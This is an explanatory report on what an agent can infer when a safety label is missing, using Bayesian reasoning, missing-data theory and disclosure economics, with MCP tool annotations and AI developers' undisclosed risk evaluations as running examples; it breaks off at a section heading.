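# What to infer when a safety label is missing

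## What a missing safety label can mean

A safety label is any statement about an item's risk that travels with the item, such as a certificate, warning, score or test report. Medicines, electrical goods and software packages carry such labels, but some items in each of these markets lack one. Deciding what to do with an unlabelled item depends partly on whether the missing label makes it more likely to be dangerous, less likely, or neither. Two bodies of theory bear on this question. Statisticians have worked out what can still be inferred from a data set when some of its values are missing, and economists have studied sellers who can choose whether to reveal the quality of their goods.

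In this report, the agent is the person or program that encounters the unlabeled item and must decide what to do. The supplier is the party that could have attached a label and did not. The omission is the absence of a label that the supplier could have attached, whatever the reason. If no label exists for that kind of item, there is no omission, and the agent can infer nothing from the lack of a label.

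In our running example, an AI assistant has to tidy a shared folder, and a server offers it a software tool for the job. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024, connects language-model applications to tools like this one, which outside suppliers write. According to a blog post by the protocol's maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a supplier may attach four optional yes-or-no hints to a tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call with the same inputs is harmless, and whether it interacts with the outside world. Our assistant sees the tool's name and description, but no hints.

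Roughly half of all suppliers' tools come with no safety label. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 locally installed servers at random from the official registry and got 195 of them to run. Of the 2,766 tools on those servers, 58.8% had no hints at all. The figure was 41.5% on a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers, so sampling only well-known servers overstates how common labeling is. For remote servers, Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, counted 98,291 tools and found 26.0% without hints. But one publisher, which fills in every field on every tool, supplied 45.0% of that collection. Excluding that publisher raises the share without hints to 47.2%.

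### Certificates, warnings and scores

A safety label can be a certificate that an item is safe, a warning that it is dangerous, or a score that places it on a scale. A missing certificate suggests danger, because a dangerous item should not have one, while a missing warning suggests safety. Every tested item has a score to report, good or bad, so a missing score suggests neither until the agent knows which scores tend to go missing.

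MCP's hints include the first two kinds. A read-only label is something like a certificate, and a destructive label is a warning. Trofimov and Novikov kept an explicit "false" separate from an empty field. An agent should do the same, because a supplier who leaves the destructive hint empty hasn't made the claim that setting it to "false" would make. Trofimov and Novikov found that suppliers declare a destructive operation for only 3.1% of tools, but this count can't show whether few tools are destructive or few suppliers disclose it.

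### Bayes' rule for an omission

Bayes' rule tells an agent how far to move. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that the tool is dangerous divided by the probability that it is safe. Write $D$ for dangerous, $S$ for safe and $O$ for the omission:

$$\frac{P(D \mid O)}{P(S \mid O)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(O \mid D)}{P(O \mid S)}$$

The left side is the posterior odds, which are the odds of danger after the agent notices that the label is missing. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, which are the odds of danger before the agent notices. The second is the likelihood ratio of omission, which is the probability of no label if the item is dangerous divided by the probability of no label if it is safe. The missing label raises the odds of danger if this ratio is above 1, lowers them if it is below 1, and leaves them unchanged if it is exactly 1.

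Suppose 100 of 1,000 tools are dangerous, so the prior odds of danger are 1 to 9. Half of the safe tools carry a safety certificate and none of the dangerous ones do. That leaves 100 dangerous tools and 450 safe ones without a certificate, so a tool without one is dangerous with probability 100/550, or 18%. The formula gives the same answer. Dangerous tools are twice as likely as safe ones to lack a certificate (1/0.5 = 2), so the posterior odds are 2 to 9 and the probability is 2/11, or 18%.

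| Who carries the label | Dangerous, unlabeled | Safe, unlabeled | Likelihood ratio of omission | Probability that an unlabeled tool is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate on 50% of safe tools | 100 | 450 | 2 | 18% |
| Certificate on 95% of safe tools | 100 | 45 | 20 | 69% |
| Warning on 80% of dangerous tools | 20 | 900 | 0.2 | 2.2% |

The first and second rows differ only in the safe suppliers' labeling habits, but an unlabeled tool is probably fine in the first and probably dangerous in the second. In the third row, a missing label is reassuring because most dangerous tools would have had a warning.

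The rule also limits how probable danger can be after an omission. Since $P(O \mid D)$ cannot exceed 1, that probability is at most the prior divided by the share of items that lack the label, so an omission can't raise the probability of danger much when most items are unlabeled. Afsar's figure for that share is 58.8%. If one tool in ten were dangerous, to pick a number for illustration, an unlabeled tool would be dangerous with probability 0.10/0.588, about 17%, even if every dangerous tool lacked hints.

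### Is absence of evidence evidence of absence?

Some people resist the idea that a blank can count as evidence at all. But if the label would have been evidence, the omission has to be evidence too. The prior is an average of the two possible posteriors, each weighted by the chance of ending up there. With $L$ for "the label is present":

$$P(D) = P(L)\,P(D \mid L) + P(O)\,P(D \mid O)$$

If seeing a certificate would lower the probability of danger below the prior, then not seeing one must raise it above the prior, because the weighted average of the two probabilities must equal the prior. In the first row of the table, 45% of tools have a certificate and none of them are dangerous, while 55% have no certificate and 18% of them are dangerous. The weighted average is 10%, which is the agent's prior.

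Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* states this law and gives an example of breaking it from the witch trials that the confessor Friedrich Spee witnessed. If an accused woman fled, her accusers took that as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had detained her and took that as proof too. An agent could distrust tools because they have no certificate, or because they have one, on the grounds that only a supplier with something to hide would insist its tool is safe, but it makes the accusers' mistake if it does both.

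The law limits the size of changes in probability as well as their direction. A LessWrong reference entry, also called *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, explains that a small chance of strong evidence one way is balanced by a large chance of weak evidence the other way. In the table, there is an 8% chance of seeing a warning, which raises the probability of danger from 10% to 100%, and a 92% chance of seeing none, which lowers it by about eight points.

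Taken literally, the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false. The philosopher Elliott Sober (2009) examined it in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* using the law of likelihood, the principle that an observation favors whichever hypothesis made it more probable. His main case is the fossil record. If finding a fossil midway between two living species favors the hypothesis that they share an ancestor, then looking for one and finding nothing must favor the hypothesis that they don't.

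It is still partly right, because failing to find something can be very weak evidence. Suppose that intermediate forms certainly existed if the species share an ancestor, that they had a one-half chance of existing otherwise, and that a search finds an existing form one time in a hundred. Finding one is then twice as probable under common ancestry (0.01 against 0.005). Finding none is almost equally probable with common ancestry (0.99) and without it (0.995). Yudkowsky makes the same point in a passage that Econlib quotes, where he says that fossils form so rarely that a gap in the record shows very little.

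Labels work the same way. If only 1% of safe tools had certificates, a missing one would move the probability of danger from 10% to 10.1%, and an agent that ignored it would lose almost nothing. The slogan is a decent rule of thumb when labels are rare, but not when they are nearly universal. It is also partly right when the agent doesn't know how common labels are among safe and dangerous items, because a missing label is still evidence but the agent can't say how strong it is.

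### Three ways for a label to go missing

The likelihood ratio depends on the missingness mechanism, the process that decides which items lack a label. According to the abstract of Donald Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), an analyst may ignore this process if two conditions hold, which Rubin calls "missing at random" and "observed at random." Stef van Buuren, in the textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, credits Rubin with the three categories that statisticians now use. These categories are easiest to see with a score, where each tool has a value that the agent would like to know.

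**Missing completely at random** means that every item has the same chance of lacking its label. Suppose a software fault in the registry deletes the scores from one in ten entries at random. Dangerous and safe tools lose their scores equally often, so the ratio is 1, and a missing score should not change the agent's belief about whether a tool is dangerous.

Scores are **missing at random** when any pattern in the gaps depends only on things the agent can observe. The name is confusing because that pattern can be strong. Suppose small and large publishers each supply 500 of 1,000 tools, and 16% of the small publishers' tools are dangerous, against 4% of the large publishers'. Small publishers leave the score off 80% of their tools because they have no staff for the paperwork, and large publishers leave it off 20%, in both cases regardless of the result. Once the agent knows who published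 a tool, the missing score is no further evidence of danger, because 64 of the 400 unlabeled tools from small publishers are dangerous, which is still 16%, and 4 of the 100 from large publishers are, which is still 4%. An agent that ignored the publisher would find that 68 of the 500 unlabeled tools are dangerous, or 13.6% compared with 10% of all tools, and might wrongly conclude that suppliers were hiding something.

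Data are **missing not at random** when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for everything observed. For example, a supplier might test its tool, get a bad score and leave the score off the listing. Readers can then learn something about the score from its omission that they could not learn from the supplier's size, age or country.

A meaningful certificate always belongs in the third category. Dangerous tools can't earn it, so its absence depends on whether the tool is dangerous, which is what the agent wants to know. This is why the certificate rows in the table have ratios above 1 even though nobody in the example is hiding anything.

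Afsar's data provide some evidence against the idea that suppliers leave hints off their riskiest tools one by one. If they did, servers with hints on only some tools should be common. Of the 194 running servers that offered any tools, 72 had hints on every tool and the other 122 had hints on none. (An earlier, unreleased run had found four mixed servers, and Afsar reports the disagreement without explaining it.) It seems much more likely that a supplier decides once, for the whole server, whether to add hints. Suppliers who skip hints altogether may still write worse tools, and since Afsar did not test how dangerous the tools were, the likelihood ratio for MCP hints remains unknown.

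### What to believe and what to do

An agent's decision should depend on how much harm a mistake would do, as well as on how likely it thinks danger is. An agent may well refuse to run a tool at 2.2% if the tool would act on the only copy of a company's accounts, but may go ahead without hesitating at 18% if it is working on throwaway files in a sealed test environment.

People confuse the two most easily when a rule assigns a meaning to the blank. Under the MCP defaults, a client program should treat a tool with no hints as able to change things, potentially destructive, unsafe to repeat and in contact with the outside world. Nobody needs to believe that 58.8% of the tools in Afsar's sample are all four of those things. The default is a cautious policy about when to ask the user for confirmation, and one can defend it while thinking that most unlabeled tools are harmless. (The maintainers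 admit that client programs vary in how strictly they follow it.)

### Labels that suppliers can fake

So far the dangerous tools have had no certificates, but MCP hints don't guarantee that. A supplier can mark a tool read-only even if its code deletes the user's files. During the original design discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it can't trust, and the answer was a compromise. The July specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires clients to treat the hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The reference page for the C# version, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, is stricter: clients should never decide whether to use a tool based on hints from an untrusted server.

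Faking labels changes what a missing label means as well as what a label means. In the earlier example of 1,000 tools, half of the 900 safe ones have certificates. If the suppliers of 90 of the 100 dangerous tools forge one, the unlabeled tools are 450 safe ones and 10 dangerous ones. An unlabeled tool is then dangerous with probability 2.2%, while a certified tool is dangerous with probability 90/540, or 17%. The certificate is now a warning sign because honest suppliers often forget the paperwork, while dishonest ones seldom do.

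Economists therefore distinguish verifiable disclosure, which a supplier can withhold but cannot falsify. A test report signed by an outside laboratory is an example, provided the agent can check the signature. The unraveling argument, in which silence ends up revealing the worst result, assumes disclosures of this kind. Whether a label qualifies depends partly on who is reading it. A read-only hint on a company's internal server may be good enough for that company's agents, because the company controls both the server and the agents and can check the code. A stranger on the internet can easily write the same hint even if it is false, so the agent can infer little from its absence about whether the tool will delete the files.

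## Finding out why the label is missing

When a tool has no safety label, an agent should first find out why. The supplier may never write safety labels, or it may label all its tools except this one. The agent should treat these two cases differently, even though the tools can look identical in a listing.

Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 tools are dangerous. Suppliers who never label anything account for 50 of the dangerous tools and 450 of the safe ones. The remaining suppliers test their tools and usually publish the results, but they withhold the label from 40 of their 50 dangerous tools and forget to label 18 of their 450 safe ones. In all, 90 dangerous tools and 468 safe ones have no label, so an agent that knows only that a label is missing should put the probability of danger at 16%. If the agent also knows the supplier's habits, the probability is 10% for a supplier who never labels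 (50 of 500) and 69% for one who usually does (40 of 58).

In general, the likelihood ratio of omission is a weighted average of the ratios for each kind of blank. Writing $k$ for a kind of blank:

$$\frac{P(O \mid D)}{P(O \mid S)} = \sum_k P(k \mid O, S)\,\frac{P(k \mid D)}{P(k \mid S)}$$

The weight for each kind of blank is its share of the safe unlabeled items. In the example, the ratio is 1 for suppliers who never label and 20 for those who usually do, so the average is (450/468 × 1) + (18/468 × 20), or about 1.7. An agent that can't tell the two kinds apart has to use 1.7 for every blank, which is too high for most of them and much too low for the rest.

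### Six reasons for a blank

The table assumes that the label is a score.

| Why the label is missing | Usual likelihood ratio of omission | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tested the item | About 1 | Above 1 if the supplier skipped the test for fear of the result |
| The supplier tested the item and withheld the result | Above 1, sometimes far above | Close to 1 if the supplier withholds good results just as often |
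| Labeling costs too much | About 1 | Above 1 if a good result would have repaid the cost |
| The supplier did not know of the label | About 1 | Above 1 if uninformed suppliers also build less carefully |
| The label got lost in transit | 1 | Above 1 if a reseller strips out bad scores |
| The label does not apply | Below 1 if exempt items are safer than the rest | Above 1 if suppliers can exempt themselves to hide a bad result |

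Most of these reasons can push the ratio above 1 even when nobody is hiding anything. For example, a supplier that has never heard of a safety label may not have heard of the safety practices behind it either, in which case its missing labels are evidence that its tools are unsafe.

An exemption is the only reason in the table that can make a missing label reassuring. A buyer has no reason to worry that a wooden toy lacks an electrical safety rating, because the toy doesn't need one and the buyer can see that it's made of wood. When the agent has to take the supplier's word that a label doesn't apply, the exemption is much less reassuring.

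With certificates, unlike scores, if the agent can establish that an honest one existed and was lost, that is as good as having it.

### Signs that tell the reasons apart

An agent can rarely observe why a label is missing, but it can check whether the supplier labels its other items. High costs, ignorance and a lack of staff tend to affect all of a supplier's items, while a supplier who hides bad results has to leave labels off the items that did badly. Our assistant can check this in seconds by listing the other tools on the same server. The check fails if the supplier has only one tool, and a supplier can defeat it by removing every label to hide one bad result.

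The agent can also check whether comparable suppliers attach the label. These should be suppliers that sell the same kind of item under the same rules, since a hobbyist and a bank face different burdens. If nearly all of them leave the label off, the omission is probably a custom of the trade. If nearly all of them attach it, this supplier's omission needs an explanation. For AI models, Free Systems' *Model Cards* lets readers compare developers' safety evidence and look for gaps in it.

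It also helps to ask whether the supplier must already have obtained the missing result. If it had to pass a test before it could sell the product, neither a lack of testing nor the cost of testing explains the missing label. The supplier may still have withheld the result, lost it, or never learned that anyone wanted to see it.

Finally, the agent or its owner can ask the supplier why the label is missing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting tests of AI systems, includes questions about "file-drawer" risks, meaning tests that someone ran but did not report. The questions cover whether developers ran an evaluation on earlier versions of a model without reporting it, and what legal, procedural or strategic constraints limited publication. A supplier can lie, but the agent can compare the stated reason with the other signs.

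### Tools without hints

The supplier of an MCP tool almost always has the information a missing hint would give, such as whether the tool deletes files, and can add the hint in a line or two of code. The other signs suggest that suppliers leave hints out from habit, although these facts alone would make a missing hint look suspicious.

No server in Afsar's random draw was mixed, meaning that it had hints on some of its tools but not others. The median server had eight tools. If suppliers decided separately for each tool, with a 41% chance of adding hints each time (the share of all tools that had them), a server with eight tools would have hints on all of them or on none only about one time in 66. Servers with a single tool can't be mixed, but there are too few of them to explain the pattern. Afsar allows that mixed servers may exist, but concludes with 95% confidence that they make up at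 most 1.53% of servers.

Suppliers also leave out fields that have nothing to do with safety. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected 1,856 tools from 100 servers, which they found by ranking GitHub projects by popularity. Every tool had the three fields that the protocol requires. Only 325 had annotations, the field that holds the safety hints. Fewer still had a description of the tool's output (234) or a display title (160), and none had an icon. Leaving out an icon doesn't conceal a danger, so the simplest explanation is that suppliers fill in the required fields and skip the rest.

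A supplier would also gain little by leaving the label blank to hide a danger, because a client that follows the protocol's defaults treats a blank as a possible danger anyway. A supplier who wanted to deceive such a client would do better to falsely write "read-only".

Old software is a poor explanation for most of the missing labels. The hints entered the protocol in March 2025, and all but one of the 195 servers that Afsar managed to run negotiated that version or a later one. However, a supplier can update its protocol library without changing its tools, so some suppliers may have written their tools before the hints existed and never updated them.

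None of this shows which innocent reason applies, because a supplier who has never heard of the hints and one who can't be bothered to add them would both leave the whole server blank. A supplier might also leave it blank because of one bad tool, and someone would have to read the code to find out.

The evidence is also incomplete. Of the 400 servers that Afsar drew, 150 failed to start, 53 required credentials and two were unavailable, so nobody knows whether their tools had hints. An agent can ignore the servers that don't start, since it can't use them either. The 53 that required credentials matter more, because agents with the right credentials do use such servers. If all 53 offer tools, the share of usable servers without hints could be anywhere from 49% to 71%, compared with 63% among those that ran.

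### Why the counts disagree

| Sample | Tools | Share without hints |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw of locally installed servers (Afsar) | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| Hand-picked reference and popular servers (Afsar) | 200 | 41.5% |
| Reachable remote servers (Trofimov and Novikov) | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| The same, without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 47.2% |
| Popular GitHub projects (Shi and colleagues) | 1,856 | 82.5% |

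The two figures for remote servers differ because one publisher labels all 44,227 of its tools. Leaving those tools out nearly halves the total but keeps the number of unlabeled tools at about 25,500. The 26.0% figure is the chance that an agent picking a remote tool at random will find no hints. Someone studying how suppliers behave should count the publisher's choice only once, and the 47.2% figure, which excludes its tools, comes closer to that.

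The remaining differences come from which servers the researchers studied. Locally installed and remote servers have different suppliers, and remote ones may more often belong to companies with staff to fill in forms. Popularity has no consistent effect on the figure. Afsar's hand-picked servers have hints more often than the random ones, while the popular projects that Shi and colleagues studied have them much less often. The hand-picked set had only 16 running servers, and some were reference servers, which usually have hints. Projects with many stars may also be older than the hints. An agent should use the figure for the kind of server it is using, and shouldn't rely on it too heavily.

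A high rate of labeling can be as uninformative as a low one, because a field's presence, as Trofimov and Novikov put it, "says little about whether it was chosen." The most common set of hints in the remote census describes a tool as read-only, non-destructive, safe to repeat and in contact with the outside world. It appears on 39.9% of all tools but only 7.3% without the largest publisher, which means that about four in five of that publisher's tools have the same four answers. The answers may all be true, but if a publisher gives every tool the same answers, its dangerous tools have them as often as its safe ones, and an agent can't use the label to tell them apart.

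Many other suppliers seem to vary their answers. Among servers with several tools and at least one hint, 76.7% use more than one combination, although on the median server the most common combination covers 79.4% of the tools. Combinations can differ because an answer differs or because a field is blank, so these figures don't show how many remote servers are partly labeled. Trofimov and Novikov decline to infer what any supplier intended. A blank would be most surprising from a publisher that otherwise never leaves one, and the assistant should check that tool more carefully.

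### Capability results without risk results

Many AI developers publish test results on what their models can do but not on how dangerous they are. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 kinds of disclosure. All of them except Midjourney, an image company, published capability results for their flagship model. Only four of those twelve, AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, also evaluated the model's risks before release and reported the results on release. The eight that did not were Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral, Writer and xAI.

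These companies know how to publish a test result, so ignorance and paperwork are weak explanations. Wan and colleagues suggest that incentives are responsible, because capability results help sell a model while risk results could expose the company to lawsuits. This is plausible, though no company has confirmed it. If it is right, a company with alarming results has more reason to withhold them than a company with dull ones.

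The count can't separate withholding from not testing, because a company fails the indicator if it runs no risk tests before release, runs them but withholds the results, or publishes the results late. Google fails, yet *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) places the report on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro among the most detailed of that spring on chemical and biological misuse. Google published that report weeks after releasing the model, which may be why it fails.

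Other indicators help narrow down why a label is missing. Amazon names the outside parties it hires to evaluate risk, so it very likely has some results that it didn't report at release. Alibaba, Mistral and xAI earned no points on any of the five risk indicators, and don't list the risks they considered. They may have tested without disclosing it, or they may not have tested at all. These two cases call for different responses (a later section covers suppliers that avoid testing).

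Some labels may seem to be missing only because the searchers didn't find them. Six companies, including Alibaba, Mistral and xAI, submitted no report, so the index team looked for their disclosures. An AI agent searching the same sources found material that the human team had missed on 8 to 17 of the 100 indicators per company. The team added this material and let the companies correct their scores, but readers still can't tell a label that nobody found from one that doesn't exist.

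Silence from any one of these companies is also fairly weak evidence about its model, because nine of the 13 lack qualifying risk results. By the limit in the previous section, an omission this common can multiply the probability of danger by at most 13/9, or about 1.4, if the agent has no other way to tell the companies apart.

### Checking a stated reason

Seven of the companies that Wan and colleagues contacted declined to take part in the index, and some gave reasons. One said it was not an AI developer, and another said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses. Both were arguing that the label doesn't apply to them. The second argument looks weak because the three highest scores went to IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), which all sell mainly to businesses.

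Another company said its team was too busy, which is harder to check. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that the share of companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Such a broad fall seems more likely to reflect a change in what companies gain or lose by taking part than many companies each having something new to hide.

Reasons can come from a template too. Anthropic's entry repeats the same sentence for 27 of the 100 indicators, stating that the information is proprietary. Google gives more specific reasons, including the danger that attackers could poison its training data or reverse-engineer its models. These reasons concern matters such as training data, computing and costs, so they don't explain why a risk result is missing.

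Sometimes a supplier's past disclosures rule out most of the innocent reasons for an omission. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, and in 2025 it named no provider. OpenAI knows whose computers it uses, and it can't have forgotten that people ask. So it chose not to disclose this, though we can't tell why from the omission, and the reason may be purely commercial.

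### GPT-4.1's missing system card

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a system card as a description of an AI system's properties and risk profile. On April 14, 2025, OpenAI launched its GPT-4.1 models without one. The technology site TechCrunch noted, in a report excerpted by AllSides (2025), that OpenAI's releases typically come with a system card. A company spokesperson explained that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model," meaning that it was not among the most advanced.

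OpenAI knew about system cards and normally published them, so this omission was selective. Its explanation amounts to saying that the label doesn't apply to GPT-4.1. That would be reassuring if less advanced models are safer and OpenAI applies its definition of a frontier model consistently. But OpenAI decides for itself what counts as a frontier model, and it advertised GPT-4.1 as better than some of its existing models on certain tests, especially in programming. Its later practice looks broader, since *GPT-5.5 Instant* is a safety card for a variant of GPT-5.5. But OpenAI may have changed its policy, so the later card doesn't show that the reason it gave in 2025 was a pretext.

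The case also shows why an agent should be careful with scores for whole companies. OpenAI is one of the four companies that passed the index's test on risk results, but the index covered only OpenAI's flagship model, o3. An agent that took the pass as a label for GPT-4.1 would have been relying on tests of a different model.

On May 14, a month after the launch, OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, which included results for GPT-4.1, as Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* reported. This shows that OpenAI had safety results for the model by mid-May, but doesn't prove that it had them at launch. Because OpenAI published these results so soon, it is unlikely to have left out the card to hide them. But it described them as a subset of its evaluations, so it may still have left out the card to hide others. An agent choosing a model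 in April had to guess what the missing card meant, but by late May it could read the published results and only had to guess about the rest.

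## Estimating the danger of unlabeled items from incomplete data

The examples so far have given the likelihood ratio of omission. In practice, an agent has to estimate it from records that leave out the items it is asking about.

Suppose a registry lists 1,000 tools. Suppliers have attached verifiable test reports to 400 of them, and 20 of those reports show that the tool is dangerous. The other 600 have no report. So 5% of the labeled tools are dangerous, and the agent wants to know the rate among the unlabeled ones.

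The easiest guess is 5% again, which would mean 50 dangerous tools in the whole registry. This guess is right if the reports are missing at random, meaning that the gaps don't depend on danger. In our registry, though, the suppliers decide which reports are missing. Many researchers routinely assume that data are missing at random, but the econometrician Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that this is rarely credible except in an ideal randomized experiment, where chance decides which outcomes go unobserved.

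### Why more data doesn't help

The agent has three unknowns: the share of all tools that are dangerous, the chance that a dangerous tool is labeled, and the chance that a safe tool is labeled. The records show only that 2% of all tools are labeled and dangerous and that 38% are labeled and safe. The 60% without labels follows from those two figures, so it adds no information. Many combinations of the three unknowns therefore fit the records.

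| Dangerous tools in the registry | Share of dangerous tools with a report | Share of safe tools with a report | Danger among unlabeled tools | Likelihood ratio of omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 39% | 0% | 0 |
| 50 | 40% | 40% | 5% | 1 |
| 140 | 14% | 44% | 20% | 1.5 |
| 320 | 6% | 56% | 50% | 2.1 |
| 620 | 3% | 100% | 100% | Infinite |

Every row produces the same 20 bad reports, 380 good ones and 600 blanks. Only in the second row are the data missing at random. A registry a thousand times larger would have the same problem, because it would also have a thousand times as many blanks.

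This is true of missing data in general, as Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved. Write $y_o$ for the observed values, $y_m$ for the missing ones and $r$ for the pattern of gaps. An analyst can split any fitted model into three factors:

$$f(y_o, y_m, r) = f(y_o \mid r)\, f(r)\, f(y_m \mid y_o, r)$$

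The first two factors describe what the analyst can see. The third describes the missing values, so no observation can test it. The analyst can therefore replace it with the factor that the missing-at-random assumption requires, and the new model will fit the observed data exactly as well as the old one. In our example, this means giving the unlabeled tools the same 5% rate as the labeled ones, which makes every row of the table the same as the second row. *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (2026) uses a related construction that also leaves the distribution of the observed data unchanged.

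Some assumptions about why data are missing can be tested when each item has several values that could be missing. For instance, an analyst may assume that whether one value is missing depends only on the item's other values. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) shows that some assumptions of this kind restrict the observed data, so a test can reject them. Passing the test doesn't prove that the assumption is right, and the test isn't available when each tool has only one label.

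Molenberghs and colleagues illustrate the problem with a survey the Slovenian government ran a month before a plebiscite on independence. Many people answered "don't know". The survey's analysts wanted to estimate the share of people who would both attend and vote yes. Two estimates that assumed the answers were missing at random gave 89.2% and 88.3%, and one that did not gave 78.2%. The actual result was 88.5%. This supports the missing-at-random assumption, as Molenberghs and colleagues say, but it is evidence about undecided Slovenians, and a supplier with a bad test result has a much clearer reason to keep quiet. The analysts also learned which estimate was best only because the vote supplied the missing answers.

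### Modeling the decision to label

A selection model describes all the tools first and then the suppliers' decisions about which to label. With $Y$ for the test result and $R$ for whether there is a report, it has the form

$$P(Y, R) = P(Y)\,P(R \mid Y)$$

Each row of the table is a selection model. To choose between the rows, the analyst has to bring in an assumption from outside.

The best-known version comes from the economist James Heckman, and it is easiest to state for a numerical score. Let tool $i$ have the score $y_i = x_i\beta + u_i$, where $x_i$ stands for its observable features and $u_i$ for everything else. The supplier publishes the score only if $z_i\gamma + v_i > 0$, where $z_i$ stands for the observable things that affect labeling. If $u_i$ and $v_i$ follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, and $v_i$ has variance 1, the average published score is

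$$E[y_i \mid x_i, z_i, \text{labeled}] = x_i\beta + \rho\,\sigma_u\,\lambda(z_i\gamma), \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{\phi(t)}{\Phi(t)}$$

Here $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of $u_i$, and $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. The last term is the selection bias. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, showed that an analyst can remove this bias with ordinary regression. The analyst first estimates each tool's chance of having a label, which gives $\lambda$, and then adds $\lambda$ to the regression for the scores as an extra variable. The value of $\lambda$ is largest for the labeled tools that were least likely to have a label, and these tools are the best available guide to the unlabeled ones.

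The method works much better if a variable in $z_i$ affects labeling but is unrelated to danger. Without one, the correction depends entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution, and *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) notes that the usual estimators can then perform poorly.

A registry could create such a variable by sending reminders at random. Suppose it draws another 1,000 tools from the same population and reminds their suppliers to attach a report. This time 700 tools get one, and 77 of the reports are bad. The reminder seems to have brought in about 300 extra reports, of which about 57, or 19%, are bad. So tools from suppliers who needed a reminder are much more likely to be dangerous than tools from those who didn't. A Heckman model extrapolates this pattern to the suppliers who ignored the reminder, and the normal curve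 it assumes determines the size of the extrapolation.

McGovern, Canning and Bärnighausen (2018), in *Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design*, used this approach on HIV tests in rural South Africa. Only 45% of the 16,947 women in the 2010 survey agreed to a test, and 27% of those tested were HIV positive. Assuming the other results were missing at random gave an estimated rate of 28%. But women in households that had received a food voucher consented more often (58% against 42%), and some interviewers were better than others at persuading people. Heckman models that treated vouchers and interviewers as affecting consent but not infection gave a rate of 33% to 35%. Models with a different joint distribution gave 37% to 39%.

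The direction of the correction is believable, since people who suspect they are infected have a reason to refuse. Its size is less certain because the survey's managers didn't hand out the vouchers at random, and because the Heckman model that relied on vouchers alone had a 95% interval of 23% to 42%, which includes the uncorrected figure.

### Modeling the unlabeled group directly

A pattern-mixture model splits the same joint distribution the other way, into a labeled group and an unlabeled one:

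$$P(Y, R) = P(Y \mid R)\,P(R)$$

For our registry, with $q$ for the rate of danger among unlabeled tools, this gives

$$P(D) = P(D \mid L)\,P(L) + P(D \mid O)\,P(O) = 0.05 \times 0.4 + q \times 0.6$$

$q$ now contains everything the agent doesn't know. Bayes' rule converts either kind of model into the other, but this one is easier to argue about because a security engineer may well have an opinion about how many unlabeled tools are dangerous, while few people have one about the correlation between $u_i$ and $v_i$.

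For scores, the usual method is to fill in the missing values as if they were missing at random, then shift them all by a fixed amount, $\delta$. *Nonignorable missing data*, another section of van Buuren's textbook, shows how to judge whether a shift is reasonable. In its example, 35% of the lowest blood pressure readings are missing but none of the highest. Even this fairly extreme mechanism makes the missing readings only 13 points lower on average than the observed ones, so a shift of 20 points would be too much. The average of the observed readings is off by just 1.6 points, because only 12% of readings are missing. Our registry is missing 60%, so a wrong guess about the unlabeled tools would cause a much larger error in the average.

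The analyst still has to choose $q$ or $\delta$, and can't check the choice against the observed data. *Nonparametric Pattern-Mixture Models for Inference with Missing Data* (2019) treats this as an advantage. Every assumption fits the observed records equally well, so if an analyst tries several on the same records, any differences between the answers must come from the assumptions.

### Assuming nothing

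Manski's starting point is to let $q$ be anything from 0 to 1. The overall rate of danger must then satisfy

$$P(D \mid L)\,P(L) \;\le\; P(D) \;\le\; P(D \mid L)\,P(L) + P(O)$$

Between 2% and 62% of the tools in the registry are dangerous. The share is 2% if all 600 unlabeled tools are safe, and 62% if all 600 are dangerous. The gap between these two figures always equals the share of items without a label.

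These bounds are certain but wide, and wide bounds have long put people off. Manski recounts that the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a similar worst-case calculation in 1954, but Cochran later decided the results were too wide to be useful. An agent that has already encountered an unlabeled tool is even worse off, because $q$ itself could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

The bounds become more useful when the analyst adds assumptions one at a time. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each assumption narrows the answer, so that readers can see how much the conclusion depends on it. If unlabeled tools are at least as dangerous as labeled ones, the range for the whole registry shrinks to 5% to 62%. The random reminder narrows the range more. In the reminded group, 77 tools are known to be dangerous and 300 are still unlabeled,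 so the rate there is between 7.7% and 37.7%. Since both groups were drawn at random from the same population, they should have nearly the same rate, and it must lie in both ranges. For the 600 unlabeled tools in the original registry, that implies a rate between 9.5% and 59.5%, leaving aside sampling error. This range is wide, but it excludes 5%, the rate among labeled tools, and it doesn't depend on assuming a normal curve.

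### Varying the odds of danger

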